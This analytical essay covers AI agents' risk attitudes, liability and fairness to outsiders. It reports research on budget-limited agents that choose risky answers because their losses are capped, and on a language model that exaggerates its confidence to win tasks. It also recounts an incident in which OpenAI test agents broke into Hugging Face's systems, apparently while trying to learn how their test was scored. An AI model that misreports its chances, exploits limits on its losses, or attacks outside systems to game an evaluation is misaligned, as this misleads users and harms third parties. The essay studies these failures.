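For example, suppose a manager has exponential utility with a risk tolerance of £10,000. His fund can take a sure profit of £200,000 or an even chance of £500,000 or nothing. If he gets 1% of the profit, he values the gamble at about £2,190 and the sure profit at £2,000, so he gambles. If he gets 5%, he values the gamble at about £6,140 and the sure profit at £10,000, so he takes the sure profit. Neither option can lose money, so his protection against losses doesn't affect his choice. The larger share makes him more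 cautious because more of his own pay is at stake. A risk-neutral agent wouldn't have this caution. Convex rewards may therefore affect the newest language models more than they affect human managers, since many of these models are almost risk-neutral when choosing between gambles.

### Agents that stop when they run out

An AI agent doesn't need a salary to be in the manager's position. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, studied agents that add up rewards over a series of decisions and have to stop when their budget reaches zero. An agent with a budget of b can't lose more than b, so it counts a result R as:

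Counted reward = max(−b, R)

In the paper's example, an assistant's budget is its user's accumulated satisfaction, and the user ends the conversation if it runs out. The assistant has a budget of 10 and one reply left.

| Reply | Possible results | Average for the user | Average the agent counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% chance of +10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 8 |
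| Extreme answer | 95% chance of +10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

The agent gives the extreme answer because a loss of 100 costs it no more than a loss of 10.

A second effect makes the agent more cautious. If many replies remain, running out of budget also forfeits later rewards, so an agent with a low budget will choose the safe reply until it has built up some satisfaction. With a large enough budget, it chooses the reply with the best average outcome. The same instruction to maximise total reward can therefore make an agent risk-seeking, risk-averse or risk-neutral, and its designer may not have intended any of these.

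Making the extreme answer's bad result count for −1,000 instead of −100 wouldn't discourage the agent from choosing it. The average in the third column would fall to −40.5, but the agent would still count the answer as 9. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that penalising a bad outcome doesn't work, and that the designer has to reward outcomes that the risky action can't produce. Here the designer would have to reward the neutral result of asking for more detail by more than 9 to beat the extreme answer. The agent would then also prefer asking for detail to the moderate answer, even though the moderate answer is much better for the user.

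They also gave five language models from 2024 and 2025 a similar problem. Each model had $1 and could choose a coin that always paid $1 or one that was equally likely to win or lose $10. The game ended if the money ran out. With ten rounds to play, all five chose the sure dollar first. With three rounds, the three reasoning models (OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the gamble, but only when the prompt let them think for as long as they needed.

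Gambling is correct for a player who never has to pay a debt. The best plan that starts with the gamble leaves the player with $6.88 on average, compared with $6.50 for the best plan that starts with the sure dollar. But if someone else has to pay the debts, the first plan leaves that person with only $1.25 on average, while taking the sure dollar every time leaves $4. These trials are presented as an illustration, not as statistical evidence, and the models were told to maximise their expected returns. The trials suggest that a model can find and use a limit on its losses, but they don't show how often an agent would do so in ordinary work.

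To protect the user, these agents have to apply her risk attitude to her own gains and losses, including those that come after their task has ended. Giving them her attitude is not enough, because a moderately cautious agent would still ignore any loss beyond its budget, as the moderately cautious fund manager did.

### Agents that want the job

An agent can also expose its user to unwanted risk by misreporting the odds. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) describes an agent that earns a fee whenever its user gives it a task, whether or not it succeeds. The agent knows whether it is likely to succeed, but the user doesn't, and it reports high or low confidence to her. She then either pays the fee or does the work herself, which costs her more than the fee but always works. She learns about the agent's performance only when she gives it a task.

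Under these assumptions, complete honesty can't last. If the user believed that every report was honest, she would blame any failure on bad luck. An agent could then claim to be confident of succeeding at a hard task without damaging its reputation if it failed.

The researchers put a language model in the agent's position and told it how likely it really was to succeed. Across 100 combinations of reputation and patience, it claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. The theory predicts a higher rate. The model apparently underestimated how readily the user would trust it, so a model that predicted users' trust more accurately might exaggerate more.

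In a second experiment, the model answered multiple-choice mathematics questions and estimated its own chances of being right. Outside the game, its average confidence was about 10 percentage points higher than its accuracy. The incentive to win tasks raised this gap to about 19 points. When the model reported confidence of 90% or more, it was right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% of the time inside it. Suppose a cautious user delegates a task only when the chance of success is at least 80%. Inside the game, she would delegate these high-confidence tasks and take a risk she had meant to refuse, even though the agent had never overridden her risk attitude.

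Arghal and colleagues estimate that a user who believed the reports would lose 68% of what she could have gained from an honest agent. Even if she knew exactly how the agent exaggerated, she could recover less than a third of this loss, because she could no longer tell easy tasks from hard ones well using the reports. The calculations assume that users follow a formula, so real people might fare better or worse.

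Paying the agent only for successes would not remove the incentive, since a 10% chance of a fee is better than none. The agent would also have to lose something when it failed. If it earned £3 for a success and lost £12 for a failure, it would gain from a task only when its chance of success was above 80%. Software has no money of its own, so its developer would have to pay the penalty or include it in the software's training.

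### People who never agreed

Unlike the client and the user, who chose their agents, a cyclist beside a self-driving car did not choose the car. The arguments for following a person's risk attitude don't give the car's passenger any authority over the cyclist. If a person's own attitude helps determine which gambles are in her interest, as Buchak argues, the passenger's attitude can't determine which gambles are in the cyclist's interest. The argument from autonomy covers what people do with their own lives, so a passenger who selects a bold setting can consent only on her own behalf, and in Thoma's lane-change case the passenger isn't in danger.

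Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) separate the people who decide about an AI system's risks, those who benefit and those exposed to them. A developer may be in the first two groups and a pedestrian only in the third. They draw on republican political theory to argue that such a person depends on the decision-makers and is in danger of being dominated by them, because they decide which risks she faces without giving her a say. They also note that imposing a risk can wrong someone without harming her, as when a reckless driver happens to miss everyone. A record without accidents therefore doesn't prove that a company has treated outsiders properly.

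The car can't use outsiders' own risk attitudes instead, because it has no information about those attitudes and one manoeuvre may affect several people whose attitudes differ. If each of them could veto a manoeuvre, nobody could drive. People therefore need a public standard that applies to strangers whatever their attitudes to risk.

### Precautions, compensation and rights

The law of negligence offers one such standard. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that someone is negligent if she omits a precaution whose cost B is less than the probability P of the harm multiplied by its size L:

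B < P × L

Suppose a safety check would remove a 1 in 2,000 chance that a delivery robot causes an injury valued at £1 million. The expected harm is £500. A company that refuses to pay £400 for the check is negligent, but one that refuses to pay £700 is not.

This rule is risk neutral. To someone with the risk function r(p) = p², a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing £1 million is as bad as losing about £1,000 for certain, so she would want the company to buy the check at £700. The formula leaves out her caution, even though she bears the loss if the robot injures her. Risk neutrality is also harder to justify here, where it saves the company money while a stranger bears the risk, than in the lane-change case, where it meant fewer deaths.

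Under strict liability, the company pays for any injury its robot causes, however careful it has been. The check still saves it £500 on average, so, as before, a risk-neutral company buys it at £400 but not at £700. But the injured person now receives £1 million. If that fully makes up for the injury, she no longer faces a gamble, so her caution gives her no reason to object. The company can pass the risk to an insurer, which can be nearly risk neutral if accidents are independent. Steven Shavell pointed out in 1980 that strict liability also affects how much of an activity people do. A careful company that is liable only for negligence pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it may run too many robots.

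Money can't fully make up for a death or a serious disability, so some philosophers appeal to a right not to have others impose risks on us. Taken literally, such a right would forbid almost all driving. Clatterbuck and colleagues quote a more moderate condition from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if it belongs to a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. A cyclist might accept some danger from traffic because ambulances and food reach her by the same roads. Someone whose street is full of delivery robots that don't deliver to her would have a complaint even if the total benefits exceeded the expected harm. Hansson's condition doesn't include a measure of fairness, which might mean equal chances or equal outcomes.

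The three standards are compatible. A regulator could cap the risk that anyone has to bear, require every precaution that passes Hand's test for risks below the cap, and make companies pay for the injuries that still happen. The cap would protect people with unusually high exposure, and compensation would make differences in caution matter less.

### Dividing risk on the road

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, turned principles like these into software. At each moment, the car generates many possible paths and, for each one, estimates every road user's risk by multiplying the probability of a collision by its likely severity on a scale from 0 to 1. The severity estimate depends on speeds, masses, the angle and place of impact, and whether the person is inside a vehicle, but deliberately not on age or sex.

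The car rejects any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, unless it has no alternative. It then scores the remaining paths on comfort, progress and four principles for distributing risk:

- the average risk to everyone should be low;
- differences between people's risks should be small;
- the worst harm that anyone could suffer should be small, however unlikely it is;
- people who create a danger should count for somewhat less, though never for nothing.

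Suppose a car can either pass a cyclist closely or leave more room, and the worst possible harm is the same either way. The figures are invented and given in units of one ten-thousandth.

| Path | Passenger's risk | Cyclist's risk | Average | Difference | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass closely | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Leave more room | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 1 | 4.5 |

Lower scores are better, so the car leaves the cyclist more room, even though this raises the total risk from 6 to 7. A car that protected only its passenger, or considered only the average, would pass closely. People who cycle and ride in cars equally often would have reason to prefer the lower total, but someone who only cycles would be safer with the equal weights.

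Geisslinger and colleagues compared their new planner with a selfish one and a standard one in 2,000 simulated scenarios. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, passengers faced similar risks with the new planner and the selfish one, but other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, faced clearly lower risks with the new planner. In the simulated accidents, however, the harm to pedestrians and cyclists was about the same with both planners. The researchers attribute this to inaccurate risk estimates and the small number of accidents. They didn't test the fourth principle, because the simulated road users could not react to the car.

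All these risks are also the car's own estimates. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) argues that reducing the risk the car estimates may increase the risk other road users perceive, for instance when they can't predict what the car will do. The paper's planner can switch between the perspectives of different road users, and the risks generally differed from one perspective to another.

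Someone still has to choose the weights, and that choice sets the car's risk attitude. Using only the average would make the car risk neutral, while using only the worst possible harm would make it extremely cautious. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights to a consensus among all road users, but they also value letting individual users choose. These aims conflict, because a passenger who sets the weights also decides how much danger cyclists face. It would be safer to let her choose only between settings that don't change other people's risks, such as comfort against speed.

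### A break-in during a test

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026) attributes the attack to a large group of OpenAI's own agents, which the company was testing at the time. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them.

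No user's risk attitude could have justified the risk to Hugging Face, which had no part in the test the agents were working on. Liability works only if someone can trace the harm to the company that caused it. In this case, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't establish until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

The case is weaker evidence about the agents' incentives. METR's account fits an agent whose objective excludes outsiders' losses, but it doesn't show that the agents weighed those losses against their gains and chose to gamble. They may not have considered Hugging Face's interests at all, in which case making them more cautious about their test scores would not have protected the company.

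### What developers owe outsiders

Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that developers have duties to everyone their agents affect. Someone who knowingly drives with bad brakes is reckless, and someone who never has them checked is negligent. Because an agent's behaviour is hard to predict, a developer who releases it without extensive tests is like the negligent driver. Clatterbuck and colleagues want these tests to cover different levels of risk aversion, and they want developers to state clearly who is responsible for what. Their proposed limits on risk settings would also help stop an agent from passing on its user's recklessness to others.

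A death in 2018 shows how a company can make someone formally responsible without giving them real control. An Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian at night while a driver was supposed to be supervising it. The car detected something 5.6 seconds before the collision but warned the driver only 0.2 seconds before, when it was travelling at 39 miles per hour and had about 3.5 metres to go. She said that Uber had told her to monitor messages while the car drove, and that she believed an automatic braking system was on. Uber had disabled it. Federal investigators named her distraction by her phone as the probable cause, but the head of their agency also blamed Uber's safety culture. A former insider said Uber had been "very clever about liability as opposed to being smart about responsibility". Prosecutors charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to a lesser offence.

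Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that a developer does not transfer responsibility to a user by asking her to approve an AI agent's plan at the last second, without the time or information to judge it. Even careful approval would not be enough for risks to outsiders, since the user can't consent for them.

Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that large numbers of bold agents could drive up prices in a market and force cautious people to take risks they would rather avoid. Something similar happens on some roads in Chicago, where traffic moves at 20 miles per hour over the limit and cautious drivers have to speed because driving much slower than everyone else is dangerous. Clatterbuck and colleagues also worry that a few companies would in effect make decisions that millions of people used to make, without the elections that restrain a government. A court could do little about either problem,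 because no single agent would have injured an identifiable person.

They also think that proper alignment will probably respect developers' own risk attitudes, because developers have so much at stake. That is reasonable for losses the developer bears, such as lawsuits and lost customers. But having a lot at stake gives a developer no more authority than a user to decide how much danger strangers should face. A developer that is behind its rivals may also have the same reason to gamble as a fund that is behind in July.

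### Harms too large to pay for

Suppose an AI company owns £50 million and has a system with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing £10 billion of damage. The expected harm is £10 million, so Hand's formula would require any effective precaution that costs less. But the company can lose only the £50 million it owns, so its own expected loss is £50,000. If it cares only about its own money, it will refuse to spend £1 million on a precaution that would prevent the disaster. Like the assistant with a budget of 10, it won't respond to a larger penalty, so strict liability works worst for the largest harms.

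Compulsory insurance helps up to a point. An insurer that must pay for damage has a reason to charge careless companies more or refuse to cover them. But insurers have limited funds too, and they can't pool the risk if copies of one system fail everywhere at once. The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and its later amendments, reactor operators must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, but the law caps their total liability. Victims depend on Congress for any compensation beyond the cap.

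The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that when an AI system causes a small accident through a failing that could have caused an uninsurable catastrophe, courts should make the company pay extra damages based on the expected harm of that catastrophe. In the example above, the company would face a cost closer to £10 million than to £50,000, while it could still pay. The proposal depends on a smaller accident happening first and on a court being able to estimate the chance of something that has never happened.

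If no warning is likely, or if nobody would be left to claim compensation, the only protection is to require precautions before the system runs. A regulator could still apply Hand's formula and count the full £10 billion, whatever the company owns. But such a disaster might happen only once, so the public couldn't rely on good and bad luck evening out over many cases, and nobody would be rich enough to share the loss. Cautious people would have good reason to ask for more protection than the formula requires, and the regulator would have to decide how much weight to give their caution.
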